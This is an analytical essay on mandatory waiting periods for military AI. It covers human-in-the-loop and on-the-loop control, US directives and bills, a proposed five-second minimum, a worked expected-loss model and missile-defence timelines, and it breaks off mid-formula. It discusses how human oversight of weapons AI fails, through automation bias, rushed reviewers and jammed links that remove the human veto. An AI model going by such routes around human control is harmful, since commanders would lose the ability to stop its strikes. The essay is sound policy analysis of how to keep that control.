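# Mandatory waiting periods for military AI and the threats that leave no time to wait

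## The conflict between waiting and responding in time

A mandatory waiting period for military AI applies when an AI system that a state uses for defence is ready to take an escalatory step. For example, the system may have classified some missile launchers across the border as about to fire and prepared a strike on them. It could carry out the strike, refuse, or hold the strike for a set time and pass it to a person, who could let it go ahead or call it off. The waiting period makes the hold compulsory, so the strike cannot go ahead until the time has passed and someone has had a chance to stop it.

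Militaries want AI in large part because it shortens the time between detecting a threat and responding to it. A waiting period restores some of that time so that a person can consider the response. The time available ranges from days in some situations to less than a second in others.

### Two ways of being wrong

A state that faces a possible attack can act on a threat that is not real (a false positive) or fail to act on one that is (a false negative). Given the same evidence, a rule that makes one of these errors less common usually makes the other more common. For example, a commander who fired on every ambiguous radar track would not miss an attack, but would eventually shoot down an airliner.

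Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a false positive from his time leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing on his patrol. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

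No AI was involved, and a human approved the shot. A pause would probably have helped only if new information had arrived during it. Every source agreed, so ten more seconds with the same reports would most likely have ended in the same order. Ramos himself thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Delay reduces false positives mainly when it brings new information, such as a report from another sensor or a radio reply from the next platoon about where it is.

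Machines with excellent records have the same problem. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that a system with high measured accuracy in detecting missile launches can still occasionally make a false detection, which could set off an unjustified nuclear strike. If a hypothetical warning system assesses its sensor data once an hour and wrongly reports an attack in one assessment out of 100,000, it will produce a false alarm about every eleven years. If real attacks are rarer than that, most of its alarms will be false.

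Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster detection will give leaders longer to decide, because somebody has to check the AI's output. Checking may use up the minutes that AI saves in spotting a launch, especially when nobody can readily explain how the system reached its conclusion.

The effect of delay on false negatives depends on how long a response can still work. A hold that ends within that time may do little harm, but a longer one leaves a real attack unanswered, however careful the review was.

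*Preventing a flash war*, an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes two cases in which commanders would have only minutes to respond. In one, an AI system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the narrow land link between Poland and Lithuania. In the other, it warns that Chinese paratroopers are on their way to Taiwan. Commanders could not practically verify the report or consult their contingency plans, and according to the essay, they might depend entirely on the machine's judgment.

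The paper still proposes a pause, modeled on the stock-exchange circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices move too fast. A battlefield equivalent would suspend or scale back offensive action once the fighting intensified past some threshold, while surveillance continued. Two opponents' AI systems may react to each other faster than any human can follow, and a pause could break that chain of reactions even if every report was accurate.

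They concede that an aggressor could stay under the threshold and gain ground. They accept that the defender may suffer short-term tactical defeats in order to keep a skirmish from growing into a wider war. That seems a defensible tradeoff on a disputed border, but a much worse one when the tactical defeat is a missile landing on a city. They also acknowledge that a financial exchange can halt every trader at once, while nobody has that power over two armies. They propose a treaty, without which the side that pauses would do so alone.

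In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum concerns approvals to field the equipment and does not change the rules for operating it.

### People, windows and weapons

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. For example, an officer looks at a proposed target and presses a key before the drone may fire. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it, as when a ship's defensive gun engages incoming missiles by itself while an operator watches, ready to switch it off. If the operator is overwhelmed or out of contact and doesn't respond, the action is blocked in the first arrangement but goes ahead in the second. A waiting period raises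 the same issue when it runs out before anyone has answered, so the rule has to specify whether the action then proceeds or stays blocked (its default at expiry).

Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* notes that neither phrase is an agreed legal category. The real degree of control depends on whether an operator can intervene before the weapon strikes. Some weapons fit neither description. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. *The New York Times* later reported that human operators had directed the drone towards the station and that its AI had then selected the specific target.

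Human approval can also be nearly worthless when the reviewer has too little time. Amoroso and colleagues cite investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call into Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military allegedly used to mark people in Gaza as bombing targets. According to one anonymous source, the human reviewer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising the bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. The same investigations reported an error rate of roughly one in ten for the system. If the account is right, human reviewers were in the loop but could catch very few of the errors.

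An escalatory action is a step that widens or intensifies a conflict, such as an air strike on a radar station inside another state. The decision window is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment when a response can still work. If a rocket will land in 40 seconds and an interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach it, the window is at most 15 seconds.

Nuclear weapons bring three more terms:

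- Launch on warning (US officials say "launch under attack") means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack and before its warheads land, as when a president orders missiles out of their silos while enemy warheads are still on their way to them.
- Riding out an attack means absorbing the strike and then deciding on a response with the forces that survive, for example the missiles on submarines at sea.
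- First use means using a nuclear weapon before an opponent has used one, for instance against an army that is winning a conventional war.

A launch on warning can also be the first use of nuclear weapons. If the warning is false, the president who launches has struck first while believing he was retaliating.

The time available differs enormously between these situations. The values below are orders of magnitude, and individual cases will fall outside them.

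| Situation | Rough time available |
|---|---|
| Intercepting a projectile close to its target | Fractions of a second to seconds |
| Missile defence | Seconds to minutes |
| Launch on warning | Minutes |
| Responding to a cyber attack | Minutes to days |
| Most decisions about nuclear first use | Days or longer |

Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) draws the same contrast for nuclear decisions, noting that leaders may have only minutes under launch on warning but days or weeks in other scenarios. Amoroso and colleagues say a missile's flight typically lasts less than 30 minutes. Leaders have less time than that to decide, because someone must first detect the launch and the order to respond must still reach the forces.

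A week is about a million times longer than half a second, so no single waiting time can suit every row of the table. One proposal sets a five-second wait, which would be longer than the whole window for stopping some projectiles and would add nothing useful to a decision about first use.

### What US policy requires

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defined a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. The stated purpose of the 2012 text was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which puts the emphasis on false positives. The updated version, the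 Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It grew from 15 pages to 24 and included a flowchart for reviewing new weapons and a working group to oversee the process, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on development in it.

Its best-known requirement is that developers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. Liang (2026) observes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. It also sets no minimum time for a person to consider an engagement before it happens. Omitting a minimum has some merit, since any fixed period long enough to help with a slow decision would disable the fastest defences, but it also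 means that nobody can tell from the phrase whether 20 seconds is enough.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review made a separate commitment to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) supports this commitment but criticizes such language for giving little detail on how nuclear powers would carry it out.

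It is unclear whether Directive 3000.09 still stands in its 2023 form. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked what safeguards would accompany any revision that reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. The 90 days ended in early September, but as of early December no reissued directive had turned up. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have a new text that it has not made easy to find.

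An unpublished revision would have a recent precedent. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without disclosing it publicly, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the monitor can still stop the action, that would be a human on the loop, and the system would act unless the operator intervened, whereas now it waits for approval. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is compatible with the doctrine because the passage on AI initiating actions is about the future. Such systems may arrive soon, since the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operational capability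 by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Congress may settle part of this by statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and spell out some of what that involves. Liang lists supervision by human operators, methods for intervening or terminating, fail-safes that allow manual control, and adequate monitoring data, but no minimum time. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which is close to what Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in November 2024.

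The House passed a less specific version in July. By mid-November the Senate had not taken up its committee's bill, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), though committee staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not enact a final text before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the work starts again under Democratic committee chairs.

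## How a waiting period works and when it is worth its cost

In the earlier example of a proposed strike on missile launchers across the border, suppose the system has classified four vehicles as launchers and the army's rule holds the strike for ten minutes while a person reviews it. Whether the delay does any good depends on what the rule's drafters decided long before: which actions start the clock, how long it runs, what the reviewer does in the meantime, what happens if nobody answers, which systems are exempt and who can set the rule aside. A bad choice on any of these can keep the rule from ever stopping a mistake, even if the army always follows it.

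### What starts the clock

The trigger defines which actions have to wait, and the easiest way around it is to call an action something else. If the rule covers "offensive strikes", an officer can argue that bombing a launcher before it fires is defensive, since it protects the troops the missile would have hit. He may well believe it, because almost every pre-emptive strike looks defensive to the side that carries it out.

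A trigger tied to physical facts leaves less to argue about, because there is a definite answer to whether a bomb will land across the border, or whether the target is a crewed vehicle or a rocket already in flight. Such a trigger will also catch some harmless actions, like a drone following an intruder fifty metres over the line, but that seems an acceptable drawback.

An operation can also advance in small steps that don't trigger the waiting period. If nobody has to review the preparations, the system may have aimed, armed and assigned its weapons before the wait begins. In one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, an order meant only to ready the launchers set off an engagement automatically, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The wait has to come before the last step that a person can still stop, and drafters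 will need engineers to identify that step.

### How long it runs and what the reviewer does

A waiting period should be no longer than the decision window, but long enough for a reviewer to find something the system missed or got wrong. For the four vehicles, the reviewer might need the ten minutes it takes to send a drone for a closer look. For a rocket 15 seconds from impact, a reviewer is unlikely to find anything before the window closes, so no waiting period would be useful. The army then has to decide in advance whether to allow the automatic response at all.

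Some advocates do not specify how long the wait should be. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*, three heads of advocacy groups ask Congress to give the operator "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". Like the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", this standard fits every weapon, but a commander could claim that almost any interval meets it.

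A waiting period alone doesn't oblige the reviewer to do anything. Ten minutes after the system proposes the strike, the screen may still show four vehicles, the label "launcher" and a confidence score, and the reviewer may have spent the whole time watching the countdown. He will probably approve. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated recommendation despite warning signs or available evidence against it. Amoroso and colleagues describe an incentive that strengthens this bias. An operator who wrongly overrides the machine takes the blame personally, while one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the AI. They add that people reason from what is in front of them and neglect what is missing. The reviewer sees four vehicles labeled as launchers and may never consider that they could be fuel trucks.

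Superiors can make this worse. In the reported Israeli case, sources said automation had raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and one said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Amoroso and colleagues call this an induced shortage of time, as opposed to the inherent shortage when a missile is already in the air. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of 100 targets would need a little over eight hours, about one ordinary shift. When commanders have created the shortage, a compulsory wait does little harm, and it gives a careful reviewer an excuse for being slow.

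A better rule requires the reviewer to make specific checks, such as opening the raw imagery, getting a report from a second sensor and writing down what else the vehicles could be. H.R. 9729, a bill that three members of the House introduced in July 2026, would partly do this. According to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), it would require the military, for five years after enactment, to verify targets against a secondary source that AI alone did not generate, which a reviewer can't do just by waiting.

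### When nobody answers

When a waiting period ends without a reply, the default can be "proceed unless stopped" or "blocked unless approved". The choice matters most when communications fail, because silence from a reviewer who has looked and has no objection looks the same as silence from a dead radio. Under "proceed unless stopped", an enemy who jams the link removes the human veto, and so does a storm or a broken antenna. Under "blocked unless approved", the same jamming disables the weapon, and an enemy who learns this will jam the link before attacking.

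Americans for Responsible Innovation call this situation the strongest operational case for autonomy, because an autonomous platform can continue its mission when another would stop. They also think it carries the highest risk of unintended engagement and escalation, since nobody can recall the weapon. Both claims seem right, so one default for every system would be a mistake. For example, interceptors over one's own city could proceed if no human responds, while strikes across a border stay blocked.

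Engineers can reduce this problem slightly. The reviewer's console could send the weapon a regular signal, and the weapon could act without a reply only while that signal keeps arriving, so that the reviewer is still able to veto the action. This doesn't help against someone who jams the signal to stop the weapon from acting.

A commander can also make the decision before the link fails. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* is by Eric Wesley, a retired US Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company and so has a commercial interest in the matter. They imagine a commander who authorises a system to attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour in a defined area, with set confidence thresholds and abort procedures. They think this may be better judgment than what they call the ritual of a last-second click by an operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has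 no time to check anything.

Advance authorisation lets the commander think at a calmer moment, but it means approving a type of target without seeing the particular vehicles. If the system mistakes a tractor for a tank, the earlier decision would not catch the error. The method suits places where few things resemble the target, such as open sea or a battlefield that civilians have left.

### Exemptions and waivers

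An exemption removes a whole class of actions from the rule, whereas a waiver lets a named person set the rule aside in a particular case. H.R. 9729 exempts US missile defences and other defensive systems that intercept, deflect or engage incoming weapons. But a battery built to hit missiles can often hit aircraft too. If the exemption covers the battery, it still applies when the battery targets a crewed aircraft. An exemption based on the type of target would avoid this, although the system can still misclassify an aircraft as a missile.

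Waivers are likely to become routine because of the incentives commanders face. Waiving the wait gets a commander a faster response that day, and the mistake that the wait would have prevented may never happen, whereas a commander who insists on the wait and loses a ship will face an inquiry. If every commander reasons this way, a one-off waiver becomes a monthly form and then a standing order for the whole theatre. This is a prediction from incentives, and militaries with a strong culture of review might resist it. Americans for Responsible Innovation would make commanders' waivers subject to congressional notification, on the model of the notices that Congress already receives about cyber operations and covert action. Notification would help much more if each waiver named a mission and expired with it than if the staff could send the same notice every month.

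### The five-second proposal

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes a wait of at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. This minimum would apply by default to lethal decisions against people or platforms, such as boats and vehicles, when the engagement is not time-critical. Services and commanders could require longer waits where many civilians are present or the action is hard to reverse.

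Systems that shoot at incoming munitions would be exempt. These would include Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles by destroying anti-tank rockets within milliseconds, and systems that shoot down artillery and mortar rounds within seconds. Commanders could also waive the minimum waiting period for operational need.

The exemption for projectiles already in flight is a good one because it depends on a physical fact. Limiting the waiting period to engagements that are not time-critical is weaker, because the people who want to fire decide what counts as time-critical. One-way attack drones would also need a ruling on whether they count as projectiles, since they are platforms until they hit something.

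The proposal should be clearer about what happens if the waiting period ends before a human decides. *Hands on the Trigger* says that the floor would make semi-autonomous operation the norm, and it defines a semi-autonomous system as one that stops and waits for human approval. On that reading, the weapon stays blocked until a human approves. But a rule that only requires five seconds to pass would also permit a weapon that waits five seconds and then fires without approval. If Congress takes up the idea, the legislation should state whether the weapon can fire without approval once the wait ends.

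Viteznik opens with an imagined naval officer whose screen shows a fast attack boat closing on an aircraft carrier, with a confidence score of 94%. She has no time to ask whether the radio emissions really come from that boat, or whether the training data included its type of hull at that angle, and she approves. The example illustrates the problem well. A five-second wait wouldn't be long enough to answer either question, but it would let her notice something odd and refuse.

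### The evidence for five seconds

A five-second wait falls comfortably within the range Viteznik describes. Below about three seconds, Viteznik writes, people cannot build even minimally effective situational awareness, meaning a grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. Longer waits improve awareness up to about seven seconds, and then the gains diminish. At about ten seconds, waiting starts to have real drawbacks.

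The first two numbers come from *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), which examines how long people need to understand the traffic around an automated car before they take back control. Thirty-four people watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway, lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked each one as slower than, as fast as or faster than their own car.

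How quickly performance levelled off depended on the question:

| What participants had to judge | Where longer clips stopped helping |
|---|---|
| Which lane the cars were in | About 3 seconds |
| How many cars there were | About 7 seconds |
| Where the cars were | About 12 seconds |
| How fast they were going, relative to the participant's car | Still improving at 20 seconds |

So "diminishing returns after seven seconds" applies to counting cars. An officer deciding whether a boat is attacking needs to know its heading and speed, which is closer to the judgment that was still improving at 20 seconds.

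The three-second minimum has even less support. Apart from the lane result, the closest evidence in the paper is a pilot test in which seven people pressed the space bar once they felt able to take over safely. The minimum was three seconds, and twelve seconds were generally enough. This pilot test hardly establishes a limit on human cognition.

Estimates from other driving studies vary. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* tested drivers in a simulator who either had control throughout or took it back 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Lu and colleagues report that drivers who took back control needed at least eight seconds to detect the hazard as well as those who had never given it up. Lu, Happee and de Winter later estimated that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds. EE World reports that Eriksson and Stanton found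 takeover times between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. A minimum based on the average driver would therefore leave many people without enough time.

Some of this probably applies to weapons operators, who would also take in a layout before they understand movement, need longer for crowded scenes, and need time to catch up if their attention was elsewhere. The number of seconds carries over badly, because a driver looks at real cars and knows what a dangerous one looks like, while a weapons operator looks at symbols that a machine has already interpreted and has to work out whether the interpretation is wrong. An unsure driver can also usually slow down at little risk, but an operator who holds fire on a real attacker may lose the ship.

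Lu and colleagues do not recommend a general lead time, because the time required depends so strongly on the traffic. They also warn that their results may underestimate it, since their participants were alert, had no other task and watched simple scenes. Training tends to reduce the time needed, and the people in their study who drove more often judged distances and speeds better. Even so, five seconds looks too short for most decisions about whether a person or vehicle is hostile.

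They also found that whether participants felt they had enough time did not reliably predict how well they did. Commanders testing such a rule would therefore learn very little from asking operators whether five seconds was enough. They would have to measure how many planted errors the operators caught.

The ten-second ceiling is based on a misreading. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), volunteers guarded a simulated checkpoint and had to shoot only at enemies. They could call up a map of friendly soldiers' positions, which was current in some rounds and ten seconds out of date in others. With the outdated map, they shot at friends significantly more often, even when the experimenters had warned them about the lag, and hit about as many enemies as with the current map.

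The ten seconds in that experiment were the age of the information, not a delay before firing, and Bryant and Smith call the choice of interval "somewhat arbitrary". The study gives no reason to think that eleven seconds of review would be worse than nine. It does show that a reviewer needs fresh data. If the screen freezes when the waiting period starts, the picture becomes more out of date each second, and the reviewer may become more likely to approve a shot at friendly forces.

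*Hands on the Trigger* recommends a five-second minimum, but it also argues that at ten seconds or less the distinction between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless, because an operator can't absorb a recommendation and override it in time. Viteznik concedes that less than ten seconds was not enough for the trained Patriot operator in 2003 and that a five-second minimum wouldn't fix the problem, though she thinks it can make a fix possible. That is a fair defence of having some minimum, but it doesn't support five seconds in particular.

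### Would it cede the initiative?

Viteznik herself raises the objection that if China or Russia fields weapons that act at machine speed, American weapons that pause for five seconds will lose engagements. Wesley and Poynton argue more generally that restraint may lead to more harm if it only makes one side slower and more vulnerable.

She replies that US systems already operate with delays. Data arrives late where there is little computing power near the front, and even Aegis and Patriot, the US Navy's and Army's air-defence systems, give human supervisors a few seconds to intervene. The fastest defences would be exempt, and commanders could waive the minimum wait for the rest.

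The point about late data is weak. Late data leaves the reviewer less time, and Bryant and Smith's volunteers show that old data can impair judgment. A five-second review would also add to the existing lag. If the supervisors of Aegis and Patriot now have only two or three seconds, a five-second minimum would slow those systems whenever they engaged a crewed aircraft, unless an exemption or waiver applied.

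Her exemptions are a better answer. An attack boat travelling at 50 knots covers about 130 metres in five seconds, which will rarely decide whether a carrier can defend itself. A missile at the speed of sound covers about 1,700 metres in the same time, but missiles are exempt. For most targets that aren't exempt, a five-second wait seems to do little harm. The objection is stronger for a fight between large numbers of drones, where a small delay on every shot could add up to a defeat. In such a fight, a reviewer would also have the least time for each target, and commanders would probably ask for a waiver.

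### A worked example

A simple model shows when a wait is worth having. All the numbers in it are invented.

An air-defence unit picks up a track that is hostile with probability 0.6 and otherwise friendly. Firing on a friend counts as a loss of 10, failing to fire on an attacker as a loss of 30, and a correct decision as no loss.

If the unit fires now, it makes a mistake only when the track is friendly, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If it holds fire altogether, the expected loss is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

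Waiting gives the unit time for a check, such as a radio call, that is right 90% of the time whether the track is friendly or hostile. The unit then fires only if the check indicates an enemy. It will wrongly spare some attackers, for an average loss of 0.6 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.8, and hit some friends, for an average loss of 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.4. The total, 2.2, is lower than the average loss from firing at once.

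But an attacker may get through while the unit waits. Let d be the probability that the chance to intercept is lost before the check comes back. If it is lost, the unit also misses attackers that the check would have identified correctly, which adds 0.6 × 0.9 × 30 × d, or 16.2d, to the expected loss. (This assumes that a friendly aircraft stays in range, so the unit can still shoot it down by mistake.) The expected loss from waiting is then 2.2 + 16.2d, which is lower than the expected loss from firing now only if d is below about 11%.

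To turn this into seconds, suppose the last moment for interception is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next minute. A five-second wait is then worth it, since it lets about 8% of the attackers through, but a seven-second wait lets almost 12% through and isn't. If the last moment falls somewhere in the next 30 seconds instead, even five seconds is too long.

The accuracy of the check matters just as much. With these numbers, the unit should fire whenever the probability that the track is hostile exceeds 25% (10 / (10 + 30)). If the check is right only 70% of the time, a "friendly" result still leaves a 39% chance that the track is hostile, so the unit should fire whatever the result. Even when the wait loses no attackers, it is worthwhile only if the check is right more than about 82% of the time.

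Some human reviewers may find that standard hard to meet. Wesley and Poynton quote a retired general who recalled that a young soldier could qualify as a tank gunner by identifying 80% of the vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8% in recognition tests. They take this as a reason not to treat human control as the standard of safety.

The comparison is less damaging to human review than it looks, because the reviewer checks the machine rather than replacing it. His value depends on how often he catches its mistakes, and people and machines fail on different things. Americans for Responsible Innovation describe an image-recognition system that classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of pieces of tape on it, which would fool few drivers. A reviewer with mediocre overall accuracy can be valuable if he is good at spotting errors like that, but one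 who defers to the machine adds nothing, however accurate he is on his own.

Now raise the cost of a mistaken action from 10 to 1,000, as for a nuclear launch, and leave everything else alone.

| Choice | Mistaken action costs 10 | Mistaken action costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4 | 400 |
| Hold | 18 | 18 |
| Wait, then follow the check (no chance lost) | 2.2 | 41.8 |

Holding is now the best choice by a wide margin. It even beats acting on the 90% check, because a positive result raises the probability of an attack only from 60% to 93%. When a mistake would be this serious, the state should be more than 97% sure before it acts.

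The result depends on keeping the loss from failing to respond at 30. That number covers only what the state loses by responding later with the forces that survive. It leaves out the damage from the attack itself, which would be far worse than missing one aircraft, because launching missiles doesn't stop the warheads already on their way. If the state expects few forces to survive, the number should be much higher. Acting at once beats holding only when the loss from failing to respond exceeds about 667.

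Even then, a check that arrives in time is better. If failing to respond carries a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 400 from acting at once, 600 from holding, and 100 + 540d from following the check, where d is the chance of losing the opportunity to respond while waiting. Waiting for the check is therefore the best choice when d is below about 56%. When a mistake would be catastrophic, it can make sense to accept a large risk of responding too late.

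The same table shows what each system should do by default when the waiting period expires. If the link is down, no check will arrive, so the system must either act now or hold. For the interceptor, in the first column, acting carries a loss of 4 and holding a loss of 18, so it should proceed. For the missiles, in the second column, the losses are 400 and 18, so they should stay in their silos.

In the model, the opponent does not react to the waiting period. A real enemy who learns that the unit waits five seconds will try to arrive within those five seconds, which raises d. He may also send decoys to use up the reviewer's attention. A military that publishes its waiting times would have to allow for both.

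### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

The example began with a 60% chance that the track was hostile. A detector's accuracy alone isn't enough to determine that probability.

Consider again the hypothetical hourly warning system, which produces about 8.76 false alarms a century. Suppose a real attack comes once a century and the system detects 99% of them. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

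real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms) = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 8.76) ≈ 10%

Nine out of ten alarms are false, although the system is right 99.999% of the time when nothing is happening. Better detection barely helps, since even if the system never missed an attack, only about 10% of its alarms would be real. To raise that share, the state has to reduce false alarms or check each alarm by other means.

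Waiting helps when the time is used to confirm the warning. If a check that is 90% accurate also indicates an attack, the probability rises from 10% to about 50%. A second such check raises it to about 90%, and a third to almost 99%, which exceeds the 97% that the nuclear example requires. This works only if the checks are independent, so three analysts who look at the same faulty satellite feed count as one check.

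The base rate isn't constant either. In a crisis that made an attack a hundred times as likely, about 92% of the same system's alarms would be real. Leaders would then have good reason to take a warning seriously, though the probability of an attack after one alarm would still be below 97%. Nobody knows the true rate in a crisis, and frightened people may overestimate it. In 1985 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and J. E. Neu published a formal model of nuclear warning and command, and in 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published one of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia. These models are more elaborate, but they still need estimates for events that have almost never happened.

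The naval officer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the 94% on her screen means that the system correctly classifies 94% of attack boats and 94% of harmless boats. If one in 50 boats that approach the carrier is hostile, a warning is right only about 24% of the time. An officer who reads the score as the chance that this boat is attacking will be far too confident, and looking at the same score for five more seconds won't fix that.

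## Missile and air defence, where the window is seconds

When an object approaches a defended ship or base, the air-defence system goes through the same six steps. A person can do something useful in most of them, but has fewer and fewer options as the seconds pass.

| Step | What the system does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Picks up an object on radar or by its heat | Keep the sensors switched on and pointed the right way |
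| Track | Measures its speed, height and heading | Radio a warning, or ask another unit what it sees |
| Classify | Labels it a missile, a hostile aircraft or a friend | Check the label against other evidence and correct it |
| Assign | Picks an interceptor | Save the interceptor for something else, or forbid the engagement |
| Fire | Launches | Approve the shot or veto it |
| Assess | Looks for the target again | Stop or approve a second shot |

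Classification is the best step for a person to check, because every later step depends on the label. If an officer first looks at the screen when the system proposes to fire, the software has already labelled the target a missile.

A crew can sometimes stop an interception after firing. In US air-defence doctrine, "hold fire" means that the crew stops shooting at a target and, if the equipment allows, destroys any interceptor already on its way to it. An interceptor that flies for 20 seconds therefore gives the crew up to 20 more seconds to notice a mistake. When there is no time to wait before firing, this may be the only chance for a person to review the decision.

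### From a third of a second to a few minutes

A rocket-propelled grenade travelling at 300 metres per second covers 100 metres in a third of a second. People need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. The crew of a vehicle with an active protection system such as Trophy therefore has to decide in advance whether the system may fire, by switching it on, or by turning it off when infantry are walking beside the vehicle.

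Guns that shoot down mortar bombs have slightly more time. If a gun can hit a bomb during its last 1,500 metres and the bomb falls at 250 metres per second, there are six seconds to aim and fire. The radar usually detects the bomb before that, so the crew might have time to look for a helicopter in the line of fire, but could not investigate much else.

The window for Aegis depends mostly on how high the threat flies, since the curve of the Earth hides a missile that skims the waves. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away (4.12 × (√20 + √5)). The missile then arrives in about 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, or about 33 seconds at 850 metres per second, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach the missile. An aircraft at normal cruising height is visible from much farther away, so the crew may have several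 minutes to identify it.

Patriot defends against aircraft and against ballistic missiles in the last part of their flight. According to the Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion*, Patriot and the higher-reaching THAAD system have only a few minutes to reach the intercept point once a warhead enters the atmosphere. That estimate seems too long for the fastest targets, since the physicist Frederick Lamb's slides in *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026) put the final phase of an intercontinental missile's flight at about 30 seconds. The shorter-range missiles that Patriot usually faces are slower.

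### What 30 seconds would cost in the boost phase

An intercontinental missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). For 20 to 30 of those minutes, its warhead coasts through space on a predictable path. This would leave time for a human decision, but lightweight decoys follow the same path. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, says nobody has solved the problem of decoys after decades of work.

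Designers would therefore like to hit the missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning and before it releases anything. On 27 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order for the missile shield now called Golden Dome. The order calls for "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept" (quoted in Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*).

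The physicists' study gives the time available against two North Korean missiles, one liquid-fuelled and one solid-fuelled. Times in the table are measured from launch unless otherwise noted.

| | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 s | 30 s |
| Earliest time to fire an interceptor | 65 s | 45 s |
| Latest useful interception | 285 s | 165 s |
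| Flight time left if the defence fires at once | 220 s | 120 s |
| Flight time left after 30 s to decide | 190 s | 90 s |
| Interceptors in orbit, firing at once | 400 | 1,600 |
| Interceptors in orbit, with 30 s to decide | 500 | 3,600 |

After detecting the launch, the defence needs another 15 to 20 seconds to work out where the missile is going before it can fire. It must also hit the missile before the engines have given the warhead enough speed to reach its target. The latest times in the table are optimistic because they leave out Alaska and the northern United States, and defending those would take away another 10 to 25 seconds.

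The study calls any extra time after the first trajectory estimate "decision time". This is in effect a waiting period, which people could use to check whether the launch is an intercontinental missile, a smaller missile or a trick, and whether their own system is working properly.

Thirty seconds of it more than doubles the number of interceptors needed against the solid-fuel missile. The interceptors circle the Earth, so only those that happen to be near North Korea at the time can reach the missile, and a shorter flight time shrinks the area each one covers. The study assumes an interceptor that accelerates at 10 g to 4 kilometres per second. Ignoring gravity, its reach after t seconds of flight is roughly

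reach ≈ 4 × (t − 20) kilometres

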